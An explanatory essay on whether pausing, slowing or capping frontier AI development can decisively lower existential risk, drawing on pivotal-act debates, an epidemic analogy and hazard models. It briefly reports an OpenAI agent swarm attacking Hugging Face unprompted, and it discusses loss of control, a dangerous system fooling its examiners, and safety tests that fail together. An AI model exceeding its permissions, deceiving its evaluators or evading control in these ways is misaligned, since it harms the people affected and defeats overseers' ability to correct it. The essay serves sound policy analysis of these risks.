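# Whether pausing or slowing AI development can be decisive

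## What does it mean to call a pause decisive?

A pause in AI development is a halt to some specified kind of AI training, research or deployment, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. It is one of several measures that affect the speed or extent of AI progress, along with release delays, slower schedules and limits on the computing power used for training. In 2023 these measures were mostly discussed in open letters, but by late 2026 some companies were trying them. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had delayed training its next model until at least January.

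People who take the dangers of AI seriously still disagree about what pausing or slowing it can achieve. The simplest version of the dispute is whether a measure that only slows or contains AI changes the outcome or just delays it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists among the common objections that "for all your efforts you'll probably just die a few years later". Grace suspects that this objection reflects a bad mental habit of treating any delay short of forever as no delay at all. Real delays are finite, so one has to ask how long they are.

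In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. He rejects the comparison to a dice throw with fixed odds, which a pause could only delay. If he is right, a pause could lower the chance of disaster, but only if somebody uses the time to improve how AI is built or governed.

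### The measures and the reasons for them

The common worry is that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control them. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The worst outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extra time would let researchers work on alignment (getting AI systems to act reliably as people intend) and let governments and the public settle on rules. Amodei (2026) made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability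 could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

Nearly all the proposals target the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that build them. Many work through compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems. Engineers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is convenient to control because chips are physical goods that governments can track and refuse to export.

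The simplest kind of pause has a fixed length. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calling for a six-month pause. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate held later that year, the debate's organisers could find nobody to argue for six months specifically. Most people thought companies needed longer than that to prepare their next large training run, so the pause might not delay anything.

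A conditional pause has a trigger, an exit condition, or both. The trigger might be a test result that shows a dangerous ability. The exit condition specifies what must be true before work resumes and who decides whether it is. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical" version, in which developers keep working until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for about as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. In the "regulatory" version, they stop until a monitoring agency exists, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, NDTV Profit's account of Amodei's proposals, describes checkpoints for individual models. When a model reaches a given threshold of capability, its developer needs evidence of particular safety properties before going further.

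Under a slowdown, development continues but reaches each level of capability later than it would have. Amodei intends "pacing" as a slowdown and says it does not mean halting training. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it includes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to build its successors. Slowdowns and pauses are not always distinct. Anthropic's own delay, which Diario TI puts at six weeks or more, paused one training run at one company and slowed the industry slightly at most.

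A capability cap is a standing limit on how capable AI systems may be. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from the end of November 2026, comes close to proposing one. It calls for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people, and for developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A limit on training compute is a cruder way to cap capability, because training methods improve and the same compute produces more capable systems each year.

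An indefinite ban, or total stop, appeals to people who think a dangerous system could fool its examiners, or do harm even from inside a test laboratory. But most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary.

### Four trends that a measure might turn

Defining a decisive measure as one that reverses the trend is ambiguous, because "the trend" could mean at least four things: the level of AI capability, the rate at which that level grows, the hazard rate (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet), or the incentive to race, which is what a developer or country stands to gain by pressing ahead while others hold back.

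Pausing, slowing and capping AI development can produce different trends in capability. Suppose an index of capability stands at 100 today and rises 10 points a year, so that after *t* years it is *I*(*t*) = 100 + 10*t*. If development pauses now for six months, the index after work resumes is *I*(*t* − 0.5), which is 5 points lower at every date than it would have been but rises at the same rate. Halving the growth rate instead gives *I*(*t*/2) = 100 + 5*t*, which still rises. A cap at 120 has no effect for two years and then holds the index at that level.

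| Years from now | No measure | Six-month pause | Halved growth | Cap at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 105 | 105 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 110 | 120 |
| 5 | 150 | 145 | 125 | 120 |
| 10 | 200 | 195 | 150 | 120 |

The index reaches 150 after 5 years with no measure, 5.5 with the pause, and 10 with halved growth. It never reaches 150 under the cap.

The straight line slightly overstates the effect of a pause, because it assumes that development resumes at its old pace. Development may resume faster if chips and methods accumulate unused during the pause, which is called an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which compute keeps growing while a laboratory pauses. The pause delays the next milestone by its full length, but it delays the end of the period of rapid progress by less, because the laboratory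 catches up.

The values in the table's columns never fall. Lowering the level of capability would require withdrawing systems that already exist. People rarely demand this, though David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, was surprised to find a group that wanted to go back to before GPT-4. If "reversing the trend" means making AI less capable than it is today, hardly any proposal under discussion attempts it.

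The hazard rate can still fall during a pause. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it is 5 in 1,000 per month while developers train ever stronger systems and 1 in 1,000 while they pause. Capability stays flat during the pause and the hazard rate drops by four fifths, but it returns to 5 in 1,000 when training resumes. Whether this drop lowers the total risk or only postpones it depends on whether the danger comes from time spent with a given system or from each advance to a stronger one. The drop is not guaranteed, either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the existing system continues to pose its own hazard during a pause, and if compute does not grow, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds exposure.

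A pause may even increase the incentive to race. When a leader pauses alone, its lead shrinks every month, so the pressure to resume grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this with one leader and one follower. In the baseline, the follower starts six months behind, and the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes. That figure is close to an assumption, since the calibration sets a 12-month catch-up time in advance, so it illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. But the pressure is real. OpenAI says its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and argues from this for standards that bind every developer. An agreement on such standards, if each side could check on the others, might reduce the gain from racing even while capability kept rising as before.

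### Slowing an epidemic and reversing one

Epidemic policy distinguishes mitigation, which slows an epidemic, from suppression, which reverses it. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London simulated how Britain and the United States could respond to COVID-19 without a vaccine, in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The two strategies differ in their effect on the reproduction number *R*, the average number of further cases that each case causes. Mitigation lowers *R* but leaves it above 1, so the epidemic still grows, but more slowly. Suppression pushes *R* below 1, so case numbers fall.

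With no measures and an initial *R* of 2.4, the simulation had 81% of the population infected and about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The best mitigation package ran for about three months and combined home isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and distancing for people over 70. It cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds and roughly halved deaths, to about 250,000. Suppression prevented far more deaths. In one version, the government kept isolation and quarantine in place throughout, imposed general distancing and school closures whenever weekly intensive-care cases passed 100, and relaxed them when cases fell to a quarter of that. About 13,000 people died over two years, with distancing in force 77% of the time.

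But Ferguson and colleagues concluded that governments would have to keep up suppression until a vaccine came, perhaps 18 months or more, because transmission would rebound as soon as they relaxed it. The more successful a temporary suppression was, the larger the later epidemic would be, since fewer people would have acquired immunity. A country that suppressed the virus and then stopped might have an epidemic comparable to the one it would have had by doing nothing. These projections date from the first weeks of a new disease, and the team stressed how uncertain they were.

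The reasoning applies to AI better than the numbers do. Mitigation halved the deaths without ever reversing the epidemic's growth, while suppression reversed the growth but, without a vaccine, might have saved few people in the end. Whether a policy reverses a trend is therefore a separate question from whether it changes the final toll. A slowdown in AI resembles mitigation. A pause or a cap looks more like suppression, because overhang, like missing immunity, could cause a rebound once the restrictions are lifted. The on-off thresholds for suppression closely resemble a conditional pause.

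The comparison has limits. Mitigation has a natural end because an epidemic runs short of people to infect, but AI progress has no similar end. Suppression also drives case numbers down, whereas a pause at most holds capability where it is, as if *R* were exactly 1. And in 2020 everybody knew they were waiting for a vaccine, while people disagree about what the equivalent would be for AI, whether a proven method of alignment, an enforceable treaty, or something else.

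### Three tests

Writers on AI have no agreed definition of a decisive measure, so the three tests below are only a working classification.

A measure passes the turning test if it turns a named trend, since "the trend" could mean any of the four above. It passes the persistence test if its effect lasts after the measure ends. It passes the outcome test if the chance of existential catastrophe ends up much lower than it would have been without the measure. From here on, a decisive measure is one that passes the persistence test and at least one of the other two. A preventive measure lowers the chance of harm while it is in force but does not change the causes of the danger.

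"Much lower" has no natural threshold. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. A pause that cut this to 19% might be worth a great deal, given what is at stake, but it would be odd to call it decisive. A cut to 5% would be decisive on almost any reading. Some writers use a stricter standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, requires a "pivotal act" to make a large positive difference a billion years later.

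Measures often pass one test and fail another. The six-month pause in the index passes the persistence test because capability stays permanently 5 points lower than it would have been, but no trend has turned after six months, and if nobody used the time, the odds of a good outcome are probably unchanged. Suppression without a vaccine passes the turning test but fails the persistence test. A pause during which researchers found a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems could pass both the persistence and outcome tests, even though it would not change the slope of the capability line.

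Permanently halving growth changes a trend and the effect lasts, so it counts as decisive about speed. But if the danger lies in reaching a certain level of capability unprepared, and nobody prepares, the catastrophe arrives later with the same odds. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) makes this complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, using the example of a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei proposes to slow from 90 km/h to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. Häggström later revised the 50 to 85, after Anthropic had offered to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei also pictures a dangerous stretch of road, but his driver slows down in order to steer. Both could agree that lower speed alone does not save the car, but they disagree about whether anyone can see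 well enough at the lower speed to steer away in time.

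## Can buying time settle the outcome?

The strictest standard for a decisive measure comes from *Pivotal act*, a page of background reading on AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted for Arbital in 2015. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to write about alignment. Under his standard, a pivotal act must make a large positive difference that is still there a billion years later. At first sight, this rules out almost every pause that anyone has proposed.

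The billion-year criterion excludes anything whose effects fade, but it doesn't help much in judging a particular proposal. A late 2021 wording on the same page is easier to apply. It describes pivotal acts as good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". On this wording, an act can be pivotal even if humanity might still lose afterwards.

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that he asks people not to stretch. He has cases like this in mind. A funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety", and a researcher who wants a paper they are sure to finish writes about self-driving trucks putting drivers out of work. Asked what this has to do with extinction, the researcher answers that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries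 find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but truck drivers' jobs are one of very many things that affect economic growth, so the paper has almost no chance of changing whether humanity survives.

Yudkowsky reasons the same way about an AI that outputs only machine-checked proofs of theorems people chose in advance. Such a system would advance mathematics, which alignment research uses. But he denies that it is pivotal, because nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. He writes that MIRI would reclassify it as a high priority if somebody thought of a way to save the world with it. So his verdict on a device can depend on whether anybody has a plan for it, and the same is true of delays.

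### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky explains the standard with a deck of cards. Each card that researchers deal is a new AI system. Most are ordinary systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants, but a few are aces, which represent superintelligences. A red ace turns out well for humanity and a black ace turns out badly. Researchers keep dealing until an ace comes up or some other card stops them.

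A card that makes the dealing 1% slower or faster makes no significant difference on his scale. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable" but not pivotal, because people would still be playing the same kind of game. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing goes on. He also imagines a joker that permanently stops any ace from coming up. That card would certainly be significant, but he adds that it would not necessarily be good, because it would rule out red aces as well as black ones. The closest policy equivalent is an irreversible ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would prevent one kind of existential catastrophe, but it might itself be another kind if humanity needs superintelligence to reach most of its potential.

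Slower dealing looks worthless here partly because the deck is fixed. If a proportion *r* of the aces are red, the first ace is red with probability *r*, however slowly anyone deals, so even a century-long pause would change only the date. But alignment researchers are trying to change the cards during the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first ace would come in ten years with a 10% chance of being red, and that each extra year of research would add five percentage points. Dealing 1% slower would add about five weeks and raise the chance to 10.5%. Dealing at half speed would add ten years and raise it to 60%. Yudkowsky chose a slowdown too small to matter at any plausible rate of research, which leaves open whether a long one could be pivotal.

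### Temporary acts on Yudkowsky's own list

Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts suggests that buying time could settle the outcome. In one example, a limited AI prevents the creation of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". Such an act directly produces only a delay. The same is true of another of his examples, "burn all GPUs" (the chips on which developers train AI), which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) criticises. Yudkowsky's point was that destroying GPUs would actually stop a careless laboratory from ending the world six months later, whereas using a chatbot to improve public debate would not. Factories could presumably make more chips, though, so burning them is a kind of pause imposed by force.

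Yudkowsky seems less sure about a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, which he lists as a borderline case without explaining why. His examples of raising human intelligence may suggest a reason, since they fall into all three of his classes. An expensive and unreliable way of adding 5 IQ points is not significant. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to at least 120 is borderline. Enhancement that made some people much smarter than anybody alive today would be pivotal. These examples differ mainly in the size of their effect. If delays work the same way, a 1% slowdown would not be significant and a complete halt would be pivotal. The world government might fall in between because its inspectors could miss a secret project, or because nobody would have decided how to use the extra time.

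The example that best explains Yudkowsky's classification doesn't involve a pause. In it, an AI can build advanced machines but cannot model human minds in detail. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal, although it neither saves nor destroys the world. The researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail.

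At that speed, each researcher gets about 27 years of thinking time per day, and a century goes by in less than four days. If rival developers were six months away from a dangerous system, each researcher would have 5,000 years before it arrived, without anyone having slowed the rivals down. Uploading and a pause both increase the amount of research people can do before the first dangerous system, which is what matters, but uploading does so by making researchers faster and a pause by giving them more time. A pause also helps every researcher in the world, not just the fifty uploads. A thousand people working through a five-year pause would do 5,000 years of work in total, as much as the fifty uploads do in a century of their own time. But in some research each result builds on the one before, and a thousand people cannot do five years of that any faster than one can. Yudkowsky specifically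 mentions decades or centuries of unrushed serial research.

Yudkowsky's verdicts on slowing AI slightly and on temporarily preventing hostile AI are consistent, given how much time each act gains, what people use it for, and whether they would have had it anyway. The uploads give alignment researchers centuries, and there would be no uploads without the AI. Yudkowsky stresses this last point, arguing that one more contribution to a large pool rarely matters but the only contribution of its kind may. A 1% slowdown gains weeks for no one in particular and adds to the delays that failed training runs and late chip deliveries already cause. A complete halt to hostile projects would give careful developers time they otherwise lack to check their work without a rival catching up.

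Most serious proposals for slowing AI lie between these. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors published a plan for delaying superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. Thomas Larsen, one of the co-authors, described development taking "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". That is about a hundred times the five weeks gained by dealing 1% slower in the example above, and nobody expects the industry to take a decade longer on its own. It is less clear how people would use the time. Kokotajlo mainly told Axios why he wants it, which is so that society has longer to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence poses.

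### Does an act have to buy ample time?

Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained on the forum LessWrong that some people were stretching "pivotal act" to mean "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

One reader replied that such a delay can qualify if there is a way to turn the extra years into a good long-term outcome. Six years is enough if somebody has a second plan that works as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Otherwise the delay has to last until the problem is solved. This reader thought Yudkowsky's own examples were open-ended, and preferred them because plans that rely on people doing something very novel within a set number of years often go wrong. Another participant said they had raised the need for a second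 plan with people in person, and that the idea was new to those people.

Another commenter proposed delaying AGI by ten years and using that time to solve the alignment problem. The commenter expected alignment to be a lot easier once researchers knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough for OpenAI to solve within its lead, which was then about six months. This proposal is better than a delay alone because it explains why time late in development might be worth more than time now. But solving alignment is only a goal, and the proposal doesn't show that ten years is long enough to reach it. Amodei's argument for an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities has the same structure.

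Not everyone agreed that the term needed protecting. One reader of Raemon's post stopped reading the Arbital page, annoyed that it attributed its vocabulary to "AI alignment researchers" when the vocabulary probably came from half a dozen people talking at MIRI's office. That is a fair complaint about the definition's authority, but it doesn't affect what a delay needs to accomplish.

A later dispute was about whether an act that buys little time can be pivotal. It began with a post whose title originally said that a pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that something which does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Martin Randall replied by citing the example of the fifty uploaded researchers and the 2021 wording, in which Yudkowsky requires a drastic rise in the chance of winning. Wentworth marked his agreement. Randall seems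 to be right, because buying time is one way of improving the odds, and there are others. A card that turned most of the aces red overnight would buy no time, but Yudkowsky would surely call it pivotal.

*Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that a project can face time pressure even without rivals. In its scenario, which is meant to be as favourable as possible, a group of people who have been improving their own intelligence, one generation after another, build a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from every competing project. They also agree to take as long as they need before launching a sovereign AI, one that would act on its own in the world according to goals they choose. Then the newest and cleverest generation notices that the latest enhancement has changed its values. The older generations could discover this at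 any moment and take away its vote, so the newest generation has a strong reason to push for an early launch, and it's probably good at persuading people. As a result, the group may adopt a goal that nobody has properly examined.

The post uses an elaborate scenario because a vaguer one would be easy to dismiss, but it also contains a simpler one, in which a whole population controls the limited AI and launching a sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. The supporters of one design have enough votes today, but their share shrinks every year, so they may launch while they still can, even if they would have preferred to wait. A government that supervised a pause and expected to lose the next election could reason similarly. Holding back every competitor would therefore remove one source of time pressure but leave others.

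### One actor or many

Critch objects to the idea that a single institution should carry out the pivotal act. In an earlier post he considered a laboratory that plans to build AGI first and then use it to shut down all other projects by hacking them, destroying their hardware or threatening them. He argued that the plan does harm long before anybody carries it out. Outsiders have reason to distrust the laboratory. It has to recruit people willing to attack other companies, and its managers may wonder whether those people will turn on them. Rival developers become afraid and hurry. Once the laboratory has its AGI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them.

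Critch accepts that someone may build an unsafe AGI if the world allows such projects to continue, but he denies that the first successful laboratory must therefore deal with these projects itself. It could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and they could then help bring in regulation.

*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* gives a simple model of how such a plan might encourage racing. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to pursue AI aggressively, which carries some probability of an existential catastrophe, scored as −1 for both. If there is no catastrophe, the developer of the first friendly AI gains more than the other. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth 0.8. If one developer is already racing and the second holds back, the second's expected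 score is −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.44.

Now suppose that the winner would immediately take control of all other AI development. Only one project finishes, so humanity runs the 20% risk once whether or not the second developer joins. Joining gives the second developer an even chance of winning and raises its expected score to −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.52. If the winner cannot stop the other project, both finish. The chance of getting through both safely is 64%, and joining is worth only −0.36 + 0.64 × 0.9, or about 0.22. In this example, the second developer therefore joins the race only if it expects the winner to carry out a pivotal act. The scores are illustrative, and the model's author admits to not having checked its results carefully. Real developers also differ in ability and can negotiate. Still, the model provides a specific mechanism for Critch's worry about intentions.

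*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* still aims for a large change of course, but through a "pivotal process" in which many states and companies each bring about part of it. Its example is an "AI immune system" for the internet, with much better security everywhere and a network of devices that disable hardware on which rogue AI seems to be running. Several governments and companies would design and install separate parts, whereas one institution imposing the whole system would be a pivotal act. The paper argues that the process would be safer because it would happen piece by piece and alarm people less. It acknowledges that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that it will succeed.

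Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary.

Critch and Yudkowsky each have a point about pauses. A pause that many governments negotiate is a pivotal process, if it is pivotal at all, and it avoids the worst of what Critch describes because no company has to plan an attack on its competitors. But a worldwide pause needs somebody to inspect data centres and some response to a country that won't allow it, which starts to resemble the monitoring regime on Yudkowsky's borderline list. How coercive it would be depends on details that the term "pivotal process" doesn't specify.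 Yudkowsky's reply is about how frightening the immune system would be, though, and doesn't answer the argument that planning to act alone makes everybody else race.

### Thresholds and layers

A more basic objection is that it's a mistake to look for decisive acts at all. A critic in the thread under Raemon's post argued that the term introduces "an artificial and confusing discontinuity" between actions that lie on a continuum, and that it encourages people to think up heroic deeds. The critic conceded that heroics can work. An armed team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and stopped the plant safely would have prevented the disaster. But complex systems seldom become safe that way. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mostly by intervening at many points and adding layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to another.

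The critic also asked readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. A defender of the term replied that AGI is new in history, so a lack of precedents tells us little, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately does something large. The critic thought a gradual path might exist. For example, developers may find that aligned systems perform better, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment without any single event standing out. The critic did not claim this pressure would be enough. Their underlying disagreement was about whether many small improvements can together produce a good future, and neither had quantitative evidence.

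Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way of counting them. They divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or blocking a long-term recovery. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then

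*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. If each layer fails half the time, *p* is one in eight, or 12.5%. If somebody improves any one of them so that it fails only a quarter of the time, *p* falls to 6.25%. It doesn't matter which layer they choose, because halving any of the three factors halves the total.

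A measure can therefore be very valuable without settling the outcome by itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it's usually best to divide a large enough budget among all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each come first. They also warn against comparing absolute changes. Reducing *c* by 0.1 lowers the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points if the other two layers each fail half the time, but by only 0.1 points if they each fail one time in ten.

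For AI, the layers may be less separate than the formula suggests. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI that kills people to stop them interfering as an "agency risk", in which something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such an AI could anticipate the survivors' plans. If it is clever enough, *g* and *e* are both close to 1, so the risk is roughly equal to *c* and nearly all the protection has to come from prevention. This is more or less Yudkowsky's view of a black ace. Prevention can itself have several layers, such as safety tests, monitoring and limits on compute, but they may fail together. Three tests that each miss a dangerous system half the time let through one in eight if their failures are independent, but one in two if the same trick fools all three. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they did not consider how layers interact.

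Counting in halvings also lets us compare their approach with the deck of cards. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to 10%, which is slightly more than three halvings (90, 45, 22.5, 11.25). Three independent measures that each halved the danger would therefore together achieve almost what Yudkowsky calls pivotal, although none would do so alone, which supports the critic. But going from 50% red to 51% cuts the chance of disaster only from 50% to 49%, a reduction of one fiftieth. It would take about 34 reductions of that size, all real and independent of each other, to halve the risk once, and about 109 to match the pivotal change.

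Yudkowsky's strongest argument for a strict standard is that if people may count indirect contributions to some large common good, almost anything qualifies, including work chosen because it was comfortable and would look good by ordinary measures. Funders then pay for research that universities would have done anyway. He thinks funders should look for the largest and cheapest gains, since it is so easy to show that a gain is not zero. A claim to have reduced the risk by a fiftieth is nearly impossible to check, so a list of 109 such claims might contain very few that are true. He concedes that his threshold is a rule of thumb, which people would not need if they could put solid numbers on how each measure changes the odds.

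Counting only pivotal measures is a good rule of thumb for choosing research projects. It works less well for judging pauses, because it would dismiss a measure that reliably halved the risk along with those that do almost nothing. A six-month pause with no plan fails both this test and one that counts partial reductions in risk. But a long pause during which researchers fixed one important weakness might well halve the risk without being pivotal.

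Whether a pause is decisive also depends on the initial level of risk. At the 20% risk that *Pause For Thought* gives, no act could improve the odds by more than 20 points, far short of the 80-point improvement of Yudkowsky's pivotal card. Halving that risk would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 90%. For somebody who puts the risk at 90%, halving it would raise the chance from 10% to 55%. Two people could therefore agree that a pause would halve the risk and still disagree about whether it drastically increases the probability of a win.

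## Does a delay lower the total risk or only postpone it?

To tell whether a pause would halve the risk, or change it at all, one has to add up the danger over the whole course of AI development. The hazard rate gives the danger at one moment, and adding it up month by month gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. If the hazard rate is 0.01 per month, the chance of getting through one month is about 0.99. The chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or roughly e^(−0.12). More generally, the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

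*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

which comes to about 11% in this case.

Hazards are easier to work with than probabilities because hazards from different months or sources can be added together. Halving *H* roughly halves *P* when the risk is small, but reduces it by a smaller proportion when the risk is large. For example, halving *H* lowers a 20% risk (*H* = 0.223) to 10.6%, but lowers a 75% risk (*H* = 1.386) only to 50%.

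A delay that only moves hazard to later months leaves the total, *H*, unchanged. A useful delay lowers *H*, but a delay can also raise it if the world is dangerous in the meantime.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard comes from being in a condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. Step hazard comes from moving to a new condition, and it is present however long anyone waits before the move.

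Suppose that switching on the first superintelligence carries a one-time 20% risk of existential catastrophe. A ten-year delay in which nobody learns anything leaves that risk at 20%. If research instead cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the delay lowers it to 20% × 0.9^10, or just under 7%.

The ten years of waiting may also be dangerous. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats add a state hazard of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 20.8% without any learning from safety research and 7.9% with it. The state hazard would have to be about 1.5% a year to cancel the benefit of that research. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, and that this was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was mostly undesirable.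 If he is right, even fairly slow safety research would make waiting worthwhile.

Developers approach superintelligence by building a series of increasingly powerful systems and putting each into use, so a pause late in the series means living with a system that is already dangerous.

### Slowing down without learning anything

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a series in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 to 1, and the hazard rate at any moment is

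λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state hazard per month of operating a system with capability *F*, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and the speed is the capability the laboratory gains per month. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves both hazards. During a pause the speed is zero, so the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

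To see what speed does by itself, suppose there is no safety knowledge. A laboratory that goes at half speed spends twice as long at every level of capability, so its total state hazard doubles. It takes the same steps, so its total step hazard does not change. If each kind of hazard contributes half of an *H* of 1.386 at full speed, going at half speed raises *H* to 2.079 and the risk from 75% to 87.5%. Gan proves more generally that a constant limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research makes a catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing and there is some hazard in operating the systems.

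This is a serious problem for the view that slower is automatically safer. Going slowly helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time, or if haste carries some danger that this formula leaves out.

### What a month of pause is worth

Imagine that the laboratory pauses for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done, one month late. Everyone is exposed to the current system for an extra month, which adds a hazard of *w*. Meanwhile, researchers add *m* to the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces every later hazard by a fraction of about *m*. If *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the research saves about *m* × *A*. The net hazard that the month saves is therefore

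*mA* − *w*.

Damon Binder in 2021 and Bostrom in 2026 derived conditions of the same kind, as Gan acknowledges.

To put numbers on this, Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, so *A* is 1.386 at the start. A month of research at the laboratory's usual level, 5% of its compute, removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which makes *m* equal to 0.086. The first system is not very dangerous, so standing still for a month costs only 0.002. The first month of pause therefore saves

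0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

A year-long pause removes less than twelve times as much hazard as a one-month pause, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month's research to remove. Twelve months of research reduces all later hazard to e^(−12 × 0.086), or 36%, of its original level, from 1.386 to 0.493. The wait itself adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which is a 40% risk.

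This 40% is an input to Gan's model, so it isn't evidence that pauses work. The AI Futures Project had judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represented this arrangement as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, and chose the value of *m* that gives 40%. Someone who thought such a pause would leave a 60% risk would need an *m* of about 0.037, less than half Gan's value.

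The model is more useful for comparing different pauses. If the laboratory moves its capability-research compute into safety research during the pause, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast and the final risk is 15%. Safety compute increases elevenfold, but knowledge grows by less because Gan assumes diminishing returns and that half of the laboratory's usual learning needs no dedicated compute. If the laboratory stops research and serves customers instead, it still learns at half the usual rate by studying the systems in use. The table shows the risk after a 12-month pause at the start, if development then follows its original path. The 76% and 57% figures come from Gan's formula.

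| Activity during the pause | Knowledge gained per month (*m*) | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 0.043 | 57% |
| Safety research continues as usual | 0.086 | 40% (an input) |
| Capability-research compute moves to safety | 0.186 | 15% |

If nothing is learned during the pause, it only adds *w* to the total risk each month. This comes to less than one percentage point over the year because the first system is fairly safe.

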